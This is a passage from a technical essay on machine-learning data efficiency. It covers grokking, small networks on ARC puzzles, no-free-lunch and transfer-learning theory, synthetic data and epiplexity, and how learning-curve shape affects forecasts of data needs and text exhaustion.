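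The Slowrun results cannot show whether the slope changed, because every entry uses the same amount of data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* gives some reason to expect that the slope did not get steeper. In its experiments, repeated or paraphrased text became a less effective substitute for new text as models and datasets grew. A saving that shrinks with more data would make the learning curve shallower than the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues found a constant saving, which would be expected if the structure of the data determines the exponent.

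### Grokking and critical dataset size

A small network trained from scratch can improve abruptly if the task has an exact rule. Power and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all the division problems. It fitted these within about 1,000 steps but took close to a million to solve the other half. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

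The jump happens during a single run, so it belongs to a training curve, not a learning curve. But whether a network groks depends on how many examples it has. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) accounts for this by comparing two ways to fit the training data. Memorising requires larger weights for every extra example, while a general rule requires the same weights however many examples there are. Weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights, which is the general rule once the dataset exceeds a critical size.

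Addition modulo 97, for example, has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. Suppose memorising takes one unit per sum and the rule takes 2,000 units in total. With 1,900 training sums, memorising takes fewer units, so the network can only guess at the remaining sums and gets about 99% of them wrong. With 2,100, the rule takes fewer units, and the network gets all the remaining sums right. About 10% more data therefore reduces the error from about 99% to zero. These unit counts are invented, and in a real network the change would be less abrupt.

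Here the network starts from random weights, uses no earlier dataset, and learns far more steeply than a power law. It does so because its prior matches the task. Weight decay favours simple solutions, and the task has one. The example is still far from a general model, because real tasks rarely have a single exact rule and noise-free labels.

A mixture of many such tasks may also have no visible cliff. Suppose a network needs 2,000 examples of a task to learn it. One mixture has ten equally common tasks. In another, half of all examples belong to the most common task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the third, and so on. The table shows the share of cases in each mixture from tasks the network has not yet learned.

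| Training examples | Ten equally common tasks | Each task half as common as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 25% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 32,000 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 64,000 | 0% | 3.1% |

When the tasks are equally common, the cliff still appears, but later, at 20,000 examples. When some tasks are more common than others, the error halves each time the data doubles, which is a power law with exponent 1. So the spread of task frequencies, rather than the number of tasks, hides the cliffs. A wide spread in difficulty would also hide them, even if the tasks were equally common.

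Natural language probably resembles the unequal mixture, as in Michaud and colleagues' account of smooth scaling. Xu and colleagues based the form of their scaling law on that account. If it is right, a general model's total loss could drop suddenly only if many abilities crossed their thresholds together. That might happen if those abilities all depended on one missing skill, but there is no sign of this so far in the smooth curves of language models.

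### Small networks on ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle sets, is a more varied test of learning from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. The transformation differs from puzzle to puzzle, so a solver cannot succeed by learning one rule.

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles with CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, the network starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, with the answer removed, so it doesn't use even the official training set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

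CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. A grid of 100 cells in ten possible colours takes about 332 bits to describe cell by cell, so three output grids take nearly 1,000. If every output is a mirror image of its input, a short rule can replace almost all of those bits. During training, the network minimises an estimate of the total description length. A network that compresses the known grids well has probably captured the rule, which it can use to fill in the missing grid.

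Much of the knowledge is built into the network's design. The network treats two puzzles as the same if they differ only in their colours or in the rotation or reflection of their grids, so it does not have to learn from examples that a rule about red squares could equally apply to blue ones.

The Tiny Recursive Model gets similar knowledge from altered copies of the data. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained this network of about 7 million parameters from scratch to improve its answer repeatedly. The training set had roughly a thousand puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles, and up to 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of each. The model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Training on the altered versions teaches the network which differences between puzzles do not matter, although they contain no new input-to-output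 transformations.

Current general models score much higher. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, gives that model 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | About a thousand puzzles, in many versions | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not public | Large-scale pretraining | 97.5% |

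The scores are only roughly comparable, because the foundation tests commercial models on a separate, unpublished set of puzzles. The developers of large models may also have trained them on ARC-style puzzles. The gap between 20% and 97.5% is still far too large for these differences to explain.

CompressARC is the best evidence here that a network can learn a varied range of tasks from a few examples without pretraining. It does not establish a cliff, because its score was measured at only one number of examples. Running it on the same puzzles with one, two and three of their pairs would give at least the start of a learning curve. The method is also specialised, with built-in assumptions that suit coloured grids. It starts from scratch on each puzzle, so it cannot get better at puzzles in general.

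### Testing a large model for a cliff

None of these attempts has produced a cliff in a large general-purpose model trained from scratch. The Slowrun reference curve, which comes from ordinary models, flattens throughout. Its log-log slope is −0.29 between 100 and 200 million tokens, then −0.21, −0.11 and −0.09 over the next three doublings.

There is less evidence for the best methods. Kim and colleagues tested only an eightfold range of data, and the Slowrun uses a single dataset size. The largest individual model in these experiments had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. A cliff could in principle appear with larger models or outside the range of data tested.

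The Slowrun could be extended to test whether the best current method learns more steeply from scratch or only lowers the curve. One could train the method on 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens, tune it separately at each size, and compare it with ordinary models tuned just as carefully. If the ordinary models needed about ten times as much data to match it at every size, the method would only have lowered the curve. If that factor rose from 3 to 10 to 30 as the datasets grew, the method would be learning more steeply, and it would count as a cliff if its own curve also bent downward on log-log axes.

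## Whether a large amount of data is always needed somewhere

A conservation principle would explain why no large general-purpose model trained from scratch has shown a cliff so far. Wang and colleagues did not specify what quantity it would conserve, and there are at least three candidates.

The claim that a large amount of data is always needed somewhere has three versions. In the per-task version, pretraining changes when a model sees the data for a task but can't reduce the total needed. In the shared-data version, a large amount of data is needed once, but many tasks can then share it. In the real-world version, a computer can generate much of the data, but a large amount must still come from people or the physical world.

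### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In 1994 Cullen Schaffer published a "conservation law for generalization performance", and in 1996 David Wolpert proved a closely related "no free lunch" theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that, according to both results, every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible problems with two classes.

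A small example shows why. Suppose there are only four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible labellings. A learner sees three of the labels and has to predict the fourth. Two labellings fit those three labels, and they disagree about the fourth, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. A method that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others by the same total amount, which is Schaffer's law.

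The law is of little use as a conservation principle for data, because data doesn't help in this setting. A learner that has seen the labels of 999,999 out of a million possible inputs can still do no better than guess the last one at random. Pretraining on other problems would not help either. The theorems prove that a learner needs some assumption about which labellings are likely, but they don't restrict where that assumption comes from.

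The average also gives equal weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. So fewer than one in 10^29 of the ways to label 1,000 inputs with two classes can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Real labels are much more compressible. Using trained networks as compressors, Goldblum and colleagues greatly shortened the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, even with the size of the network included in the compressed length.

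If the true rule is short, a preference for short rules can stand in for data. With 95% probability, the test error of a rule that takes K bits to write down exceeds its error on n training examples by at most about

√((0.69·K + 3)/(2n))

A 1,000-bit rule needs 10,000 examples to bring this limit down to 19 percentage points, while a 100-bit rule needs only 1,000.

The length of a rule depends on the language one writes it in. A rule for recognising cats is very long in terms of pixels, but would be short in a language with a command for "has whiskers". One can think of pretraining as supplying such a language. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a network that has a suitable language from the start.

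Untrained networks have some preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already favour simple number sequences, and that GPT-3 does too, more strongly in its larger versions. Even networks designed for photographs learned to predict advertising clicks and flight delays from tables rearranged into images. But a general preference for simplicity cannot be enough for learning from a handful of examples, because ordinary networks have it and still follow power laws.

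### Paying once for shared features

The theory of transfer learning better supports the shared-cost version of a conservation principle. Jonathan Baxter published the first general bounds in 2000. The usual assumption is that every task has a shared step, which turns the input into features, and a task-specific step, which turns the features into an answer.

In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) write C(H) for the complexity of the shared step and C(F) for the complexity of the task-specific step. Learning the features from t tasks takes about C(H) + t·C(F) samples in total. Each new task then takes about C(F) samples, compared with about C(H) + C(F) if it were learned without the other tasks.

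Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) worked out the linear case in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. Each input consists of d numbers, each of the k shared features is a weighted sum of them, and the answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. With M samples from earlier tasks and n from the new one, the error on the new task is at most about

d·k/M + k/n

A learner with only the new task's data has an error of about d/n.

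Suppose d is 10,000 and k is 10. Up to constant factors, learning one task alone takes 10,000 samples. Learning the features takes 100,000 samples across tasks. After that, each task takes 10 samples.

| Number of tasks | Total if learned separately | Total with shared features | Shared total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,010 | 100,010 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,100 | 10,010 |
| 11 | 110,000 | 100,110 | 9,101 |
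| 100 | 1 million | 101,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 200,000 | 20 |

Sharing requires less data than learning each task separately once there are at least eleven tasks. The per-task version of the principle is false in this setting, because the data needed per task falls from 10,000 samples to 20, even counting every earlier sample. It can't fall below 10, because the k/n term stays the same however large M becomes. This term corresponds to the transfer gap in Barnett's law.

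The eleventh task is only an approximate threshold, even apart from the constants. The bound of Du and colleagues applies to a typical new task. In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) prove a bound that covers any individual new task. Under that bound, learning the features takes d·k² samples, or a million, so sharing saves data only from the 101st task.

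These bounds all give an amount of data that is enough. A conservation principle requires a proof that less data is not enough, and *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* contains one. With n samples in total, no method is guaranteed to recover the space of features to within an angle whose sine is smaller than about √(d·k/n). The product d·k is roughly k(d − k), the number of free values that specify this space, which is 99,900 in the example.

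Of these results, this one comes closest to proving the shared-cost version, but it assumes that the features could be any 10 directions in the 10,000-dimensional space. If an engineer already knew that the right set was one of a thousand candidates, the learner would only have to choose among them, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem therefore shows that the learner needs either the data or knowledge that replaces it.

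Without noise, least squares has a cliff where the number of examples equals the number of unknowns, as in Wang and colleagues' five-input problem. In this example, the cliff is at 10,000 examples for a learner without the features and at 10 for a learner with them. Pretraining moves the cliff to a much smaller dataset, but the learner trained from scratch also has one. So even a full proof of the shared-cost version would mean only that cliff-learning from scratch comes late, and would not rule it out.

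### What the earlier tasks have to contain

A large total amount of data is not enough if the earlier tasks are too alike. If none of them uses a particular feature, their data contain no information about it and can't help a model learn that feature for a new task. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore require the tasks to be diverse, meaning that together they use every direction in the space of features. CLIP may have done badly on house numbers because its captions weren't diverse enough.

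The number of tasks can matter more than the number of samples. Andreas Maurer and colleagues showed earlier that, assuming only that tasks are drawn at random from some population, the error due to the features shrinks as more tasks are added, but extra samples from the same tasks may not reduce it. Luo and colleagues saw something similar in images, where adding new pretraining classes kept helping after adding more images of the old classes had stopped helping. The large amount of data needed may therefore be a large number of different things to learn.

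Freezing features learned from limited data also limits how low the error can go. With ten million earlier samples, the bound in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* leaves an error of about 0.1 in the example. A learner trained from scratch reaches that error with 100,000 samples of the new task, and with more samples its error falls below that of the frozen features. Linear probes on image models levelled off in the same way.

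Under these bounds, more pretraining does not change how fast the error falls with task data. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) presents a method for which it does. The method picks the features that make the task-specific step as simple as possible for the earlier tasks. Its error on a new task falls roughly as n^(−β), where β approaches an ideal value as m, the number of samples per earlier task, grows.

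β approaches its limit extremely slowly, because the shortfall is proportional to 1/(ln m)^γ, with γ at most 1. In the best case, going from a million samples to a trillion halves the shortfall. The proof also assumes that the family of possible features meets a certain condition, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave constructing such a family as an open problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues, better CLIP models did not have steeper late slopes, though a change this slow would be hard to detect across three models.

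### The bill for CLIP

OpenAI pretrained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text, 8,000 times as many as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 were the only task, pretraining would have used far more data than it could save.

Suppose instead that CLIP serves many tasks and reduces the images each one needs from 50,000 to 50, the thousandfold saving that Wang and colleagues estimated. Each task then saves 49,950 images, and the total saved exceeds the number of pretraining pairs at task 8,009. Their estimate came from LAION's version of the model, which was trained on about two billion pairs and would need about 40,000 tasks. Fewer tasks are needed when each one saves more images. Zero-shot CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. If each task saved that many images, CLIP would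 need 313 tasks.

These figures depend on what counts as a separate task. Choosing ten classes from a list of 1,000 everyday objects gives about 2.6×10^23 possible tasks, and CLIP could attempt most of them. But a from-scratch model trained once on all 1,000 objects could too, so these tasks hardly count as separate. The comparison also treats a caption copied from the web as equal to a label someone was paid to write.

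CLIP is a good example of one large dataset serving many tasks, but it doesn't establish that the dataset had to be this large. To show that, one would need to know the smallest dataset from which any method could learn equally good features, and 400 million examples is only what one method used.

### Building in what the data would teach

Engineers can sometimes build part of the prior into the network. Suppose that rotating a puzzle's grid by a quarter turn or reflecting it doesn't change the right answer. Each grid then has eight equivalent versions. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that these versions share an answer, whereas a network with the symmetry built in treats them as the same grid, so each example can be worth up to eight examples for an ordinary network.

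CompressARC has such symmetries built into its design, so it doesn't need examples to learn them. The Tiny Recursive Model learns them from examples that a computer generated by altering the training puzzles. Neither model required anyone to collect more puzzles.

A symmetry by itself usually reduces the data needed by a constant factor, which lowers the learning curve without making it steeper. The penalty on high frequencies in Wang and colleagues' wave problem had a larger effect because it left the network with only 25 unknown numbers. Built-in knowledge produces a cliff in the learning curve when it leaves the learner almost nothing to learn from data.

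The conservation principle can be tested only if "data" means what goes into the training pipeline. A defender could argue that engineers know about symmetries from their own experience, and that this experience is data too. But if every useful assumption counts as somebody's data, no experiment could contradict the principle.

A better defence is that people can write down very little of what a general model needs. The rule about rotated grids takes a line of code, but nobody has managed to write down what distinguishes a cat from a dog in a photograph, and early image systems with hand-designed features performed worse than networks that learned their own. On this view, data is necessary in practice because the knowledge is too long and complicated to program, even though no theorem rules out programming it.

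### Data that a computer generates

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Its network still trained on an enormous number of positions, but the program generated them by playing tens of millions of games against itself instead of collecting them from human games.

The real-world version of the principle is therefore false for board games. However, the rules of chess describe the game completely and a computer can always tell who has won, whereas no such set of rules exists for a photograph of a street.

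TabPFN is a more telling case because its final tasks are real. It predicts one column of a table, such as a table of patient records, from the others. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) presents the current version, which was trained on about 130 million artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. Given a real table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing entries without changing its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned conventional methods.

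So a network can learn a good general way of using small datasets without seeing any real ones. But the artificial tables contained no facts about patients, so TabPFN still has to get those from the labelled rows of the real table. Its designers also chose what kinds of artificial tables to generate, and the method works because real tables resemble them closely enough.

Language is harder to generate from rules. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model first on a formal language, consisting of strings of matching brackets, and then on ordinary text. A model with a billion parameters reached the same loss as one trained only on text, using a third fewer tokens in total, including the bracket strings. Matching brackets apparently prepared the model for sentences in which a word depends on another word much earlier. But the model still needed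 most of the text, because bracket strings could not teach it what words mean.

Generated data can teach methods and anything that follows from rules the designers know. It cannot supply facts that are independent of those rules, such as which word a language uses for an animal, so a model without data on such a fact can only guess. Real-world data is therefore still needed, but only for facts like these. How much a general model needs depends on how much of its ability consists of them, which nobody has measured.

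### Information created by computation

AlphaZero also raises a puzzle about where its knowledge came from. The trained network takes up megabytes, but the rules of chess and the training algorithm are short. In Shannon's information theory, a deterministic process cannot add information to its input. It can increase Kolmogorov complexity, but by at most about the length of the program. By either measure, the trained network contains almost no information beyond what is in the short program that produced it.

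Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could rerun AlphaZero's training instantly, so it would learn nothing from the trained network. For an observer with limited computing power, having the algorithm is very different from having the trained network.

Their alternative measure starts from all programs that can predict the data within a time limit T. It selects the program that minimises

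length of the program + expected length of the data when the program is used to compress it

For the selected program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that learner. A long list of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

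Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells that were on or off, and a fixed rule set a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to take a starting row and predict the row 48 steps later, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | Course of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
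|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Learned quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow, steady progress | Medium | High |

The three programs are about equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Computation can evidently create learnable structure from a very short program, but most of what a computer could generate would be useless for training, so the choice of synthetic data matters a lot.

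Whether the structure is new depends on the learner. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues found a similar collapse when the learner had more computing power. They compared a model that predicted the final state of rule 54 directly with one that could work through the steps in between. The step-by-step model did worse with little compute. Past a compute threshold, it suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had found the short rule and could apply it.

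Generated examples can therefore be seen as stored computation. A learner with the rules and enough time could in principle do without them, but a learner with less time needs them because they contain the results of computation it cannot do itself. So in closed worlds like chess, data and computation can substitute for each other, and no fixed amount of data is always needed.

Even the order of existing data changes what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games, with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After finetuning, the models trained with the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

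Epiplexity may be a better candidate for a conserved quantity than the number of examples. More than 99% of the information in a large set of CIFAR-style images was random detail, such as the exact value of each pixel, whereas web text had the most structure of the data they compared. For data that follows a scaling law like Chinchilla's, they derive a limit on the structure in D tokens:

β/(1 − β) · B · D^(1−β)

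With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a trillion tokens contain about 9 gigabytes of structure, roughly 2.5% of all the information in the text. Ten times as much text contains only 4.3 times as much structure. These figures are rough because they come from the simpler of two ways to estimate this structure (epiplexity), which typically gives estimates several times higher than the stricter one.

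One possible principle, stated in terms of epiplexity, is that a model must acquire a certain amount of structure from collected data, design or computation before it can learn a new task quickly. Nobody has proved this. The principle would also need a measure of how relevant the structure is to the task, because epiplexity counts all structure equally. Knowledge of cellular automata, for example, may not help a model with photographs of cats.

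### Whether people are a counterexample

A common estimate is that a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. Children can also recognise a new kind of animal after seeing one or two. If a child counts as a learner that starts from scratch, it looks doubtful that learning from few examples always depends on a large amount of data shared across tasks.

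One reply is that children take in far more than words. Yann LeCun has argued that by age four, a child has received more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. If the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the optic nerves carry two megabytes per second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, roughly 20 times the size of Chinchilla's training text.

Counting bytes probably exaggerates what vision contributes, because each moment looks much like the one before. Finzi and colleagues estimated that video contains less structure than still images of the same resolution, probably for this reason. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so children do not need visual data to learn a language from so few words. Blind children still have touch, hearing and other people, and they can choose what to explore and ask about, unlike a model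 trained on fixed text.

The other reply is that evolution did the pretraining. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that much animal behaviour depends on wiring that the genome specifies, and that animals learn less from experience than machine learning researchers tend to assume. Many animals can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned it from experience.

The genome limits how much information evolution could have passed on. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. By comparison, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, so it must mostly encode rules for growing a brain and for learning. In this respect, it is more like a network's architecture and training algorithm than a set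 of pretrained weights.

Although the prior is small, evolution tested an immense number of organisms over hundreds of millions of years to find it. If their lives count as data, people fit the shared-cost version easily. But a developer with an equally good prior would not have to repeat that history, just as a child does not. The human case is therefore good evidence that a compact prior can make language learnable from about 100 million words. It leaves open whether engineers could find such a prior without a search that uses a vast amount of data or computation.

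## What the shape of the curve means for forecasts

Nobody knows whether engineers can find a prior as good as a child's, so forecasters have to work from the learning curves of existing methods. They usually measure a few points and extend the trend, which can overestimate the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more if the curve has a slow start or a cliff.

### Extending a curve from a few points

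In the earlier example of the rectified law, a finetuned model's loss after D examples is 300/(100 + √D) + 1. The loss is 3.73 at 100 examples and 3.50 at 400. On log-log axes, a straight line through these two points reaches a loss of 2 at about 91 million examples, but the model needs only 40,000. The table repeats the forecast with larger datasets.

| Dataset sizes measured | Slope | Examples forecast for a loss of 2 |
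|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 | −0.045 | 91 million |
| 400 and 1,600 | −0.078 | 540,000 |
| 1,600 and 6,400 | −0.119 | 72,500 |
| 6,400 and 25,600 | −0.154 | 41,400 |

A company that ran a pilot with a few hundred examples might give up on a task it could afford. The last forecast is nearly right, but the company can make it only after collecting more than half the data it needs.

A line drawn from the steepest point, by contrast, predicts too low a loss for larger datasets. At 40,000 examples the slope is −1/6, and a line with that slope reaches a loss of 1 at about 2.6 million examples. The actual curve never reaches 1, which is its floor. It reaches 1.1 at 8.4 million examples, whereas the line reaches 1.1 at 1.4 million.

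A true cliff is even harder to predict. With 100 unknowns and no noise, the expected error of least squares after n examples is 1 − n/100, so it is 0.9 at 10 examples and 0.8 at 20. A straight log-log line through those two points reaches an error of 0.01 at about 3 trillion examples, while the actual error reaches 0.01 at 99 examples.

Using the right formula is of limited help, because points from the slow start contain little information about the floor or the final slope. Lin and colleagues found that fitting their whole law was unreliable when they had only a small part of the data. They wanted to choose the best of many models to finetune, so they used a simpler method. They finetuned each model on the largest subset they could, then kept halving the subset until the results left the straight part of the curve. They then fitted a line to the results on the straight part and extended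 it.

The method found nearly the best model with hundreds of times less compute than finetuning every model on all the data. Choosing by model size, by performance before finetuning, or by performance on one small subset was much less reliable, and sometimes ranked the worse models higher. The method leaves out the floor, which matters less when ranking models than when deciding whether any of them can reach a target.

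### How much depends on the exponent

If the loss above the floor falls as f^(−β), where f is the amount of finetuning data, then halving that loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The table applies this formula to the exponents Barnett fitted. The last column uses the ends of his 95% intervals for β.

| Dataset | β | Data needed to halve the loss above the floor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome of a cat | 0.228 | 21 times | 13 to 108 |
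| Company emails | 0.159 | 78 times | 51 to 356 |
| Statistics textbook | 0.126 | 245 times | 108 to 3,160 |
| Invented encyclopedia | 0.123 | 280 times | 99 to 1,370 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.059 | 126,500 times | 20,000 to 84 million |

The exponent for the mathematics papers is about half the one for the encyclopedia, but the data requirement is 450 times as large. Barnett's largest finetuning set was only 110 times the size of his smallest, so the last three rows are extrapolations.

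Halving the loss above the floor also reduces total loss more on some datasets than on others. With the largest finetuning set, it would cut the total loss from about 1.65 to 1.09 on the encyclopedia, but only from 1.89 to 1.83 on the mathematics papers, where most of the loss is irreducible. A forecaster therefore needs to know the floor as well as the exponent to judge whether more data is worth buying.

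### Estimating data needs from 32 labelled examples

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict a whole curve without measuring any points on it. They first finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, including some from law, medicine and finance, with 50 to 5,000 examples. Performance on some tasks improved almost immediately, while on others it barely changed until the dataset reached a certain size and then improved a great deal. Performance before finetuning was a poor predictor of which pattern a task would follow.

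Je and Raffel's method compares the gradients of labelled examples. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If a task's examples push the weights in similar directions, learning from one should help with the others, so the task should need few examples. They take 32 examples from those the model is least confident about and compute the median similarity between pairs of gradients.

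A linear formula converts this similarity into a, the area under the learning curve. Here 0 on the vertical axis is performance before finetuning and 1 is the best performance they expect, usually human level. They then assume that the curve has the form

progress = x^p, with p = (1 − a)/a

where x is the dataset size on a log scale that runs from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for 5,000 examples. If a is 0.6, p is 2/3, and the model gets 80% of the way to its best performance at about 440 examples.

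The predicted area was off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for simpler measures. In the example, an error of that size in either direction would give an estimate of about 190 or 830 examples. So the method is typically accurate to within about a factor of two, far better than a straight line drawn through a slow start. For the 80% target, it led to about 750 unnecessary labels per task, compared with 3,200 for a team that labels all 5,000 examples at once. It also took one extra training run, compared with four for a team that added labels step by step.

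The figure of 32 labels doesn't include the data needed to fit the linear formula. To predict each task, Je and Raffel used the full learning curves of the other 29 tasks, and a different model needs its own formula. Collecting those curves makes sense for someone who will use the same model on many new tasks.

The method also assumes that 5,000 examples will bring the model close to its best performance, and that this best performance is known. On two broad sets of exam questions, MMLU and MedMCQA, the model was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples, and the predictions got worse. Not knowing the highest achievable accuracy causes the same problem here as not knowing the lowest achievable loss.

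### What each version of the principle predicts

Forecasts about whole fields also depend on whether every task needs its own large dataset. The three versions of the conservation principle imply different answers. It is also possible that none of them holds, and that a model trained from scratch could have a steep learning curve.

| Version | Shortage of public text | Cost of entering a new field | Automation of many tasks |
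|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task | Limits only tasks that rely on text | A full dataset every time | One by one, as data arrives |
| Shared-data | Matters until the shared features are good enough | Only the task-specific data | Possible in large groups |
| Real-world | Less serious where computers can generate and check data | Depends on how many facts someone must collect | Earliest in mathematics and software |
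| None | Matters little | Low for whoever has the method | Possible with little warning |

The per-task version fits the evidence worst, since features learned once have been useful for many image and language tasks. But it's nearly right for a task with a large transfer gap, where the developer still has to collect most of the data. The shared-data and real-world versions could both be true, since a general model might need one large dataset for its shared features, and part of that dataset might have to come from the physical world.

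Even if the shared-data version is right, a better general model won't necessarily automate many tasks at once. Suppose a company is willing to collect up to 1,000 examples per task, and a new model cuts the number each task needs by 90%. If the tasks used to need between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the company can now automate all of them. If their needs were spread evenly on a log scale from 1,000 to 10 billion, it can automate only a seventh of them. So a forecast of sudden, broad automation needs evidence that tasks have similar data requirements, which steep learning curves on individual tasks don't provide.

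### When the text runs out

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has already revised the best-known forecast about data limits once. In 2022, it projected that language models would use up the stock of high-quality text around 2024, with 90% intervals ending in 2025.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised this forecast. It estimates the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects an 80% chance that models will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

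The supply had grown in two ways. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The first forecast had underestimated the amount of usable text, and better methods could expand the supply again.

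The date when text runs out also depends on how much use developers expect their models to get. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. According to Villalobos and colleagues, training on five times that ratio would exhaust the stock of text by 2027, and a hundred times would have exhausted it by 2025. Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that developers had already run out in 2024, but outsiders can't easily check such claims for closed models.

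Epoch AI's later forecast, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives more weight to ways around the limit. It says that the datasets of general-purpose models had recently grown 2.7-fold a year. It predicts that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data in general will not, because developers can use images, video and generated data.

At that growth rate, a method that only lowers the learning curve would not delay the exhaustion of training text by much. The best entry in the Slowrun contest needed about a twelfth of the reference model's data. If the same saving held for the largest models, it would postpone exhaustion by 2.5 years. Part of that saving comes from repeating the text, which Villalobos and colleagues had already counted, so the delay would be closer to one or two years. A method that made the curve steeper would help much more, because its saving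 would grow with the dataset.

Developers could also keep the text fixed and make the models larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as a compute increase of up to a hundredfold before it stops helping. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a similar figure of about 56. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the size term makes up about half the loss above the floor, and unlimited parameters would remove that half. Reducing the rest would require more data or a better way to learn from it.

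### Transfer gaps as a measure of difficulty

Barnett proposes the transfer gap as a guide to how hard a task will be to automate in fields that have hardly any data of their own, where we can learn little from a shortage of text. He notes that language is extremely complicated, yet machine translation became good fairly early, and he thinks this is because the web contains so much text. If so, the difficulty of a task depends less on its complexity than on how far it lies from some large, cheap source of data.

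His law can also show how a developer should divide a budget between pretraining and task data. Let s be the share of the loss above the floor that further pretraining could remove. Setting the gain from an extra dollar equal on both sides gives

spending on finetuning data / spending on pretraining = β/(α·s)

where α is the exponent for pretraining. For the invented encyclopedia at the end of Pythia's pretraining, s is about 2%, and the ratio is 9. For the mathematics papers, s is about 20%, and the ratio is 0.4. So if these models had the right amount of pretraining, a developer should have spent nine times as much on encyclopedia data as on pretraining, but less than half as much on mathematics data.

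If a hundred similar tasks share the pretraining, the same ratio applies to their total spending. A single task rarely justifies a large pretraining run, but many tasks together might, even when the transfer gap is large for each one.

Barnett says it would be premature to draw firm conclusions about automation from his study. He tested one model size, and he suspects that larger models have smaller gaps. Also, a developer would want to know how well the model does the job, which the gap may not show because it is measured in loss per token.

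### Whether reinforcement learning needs its own pretraining

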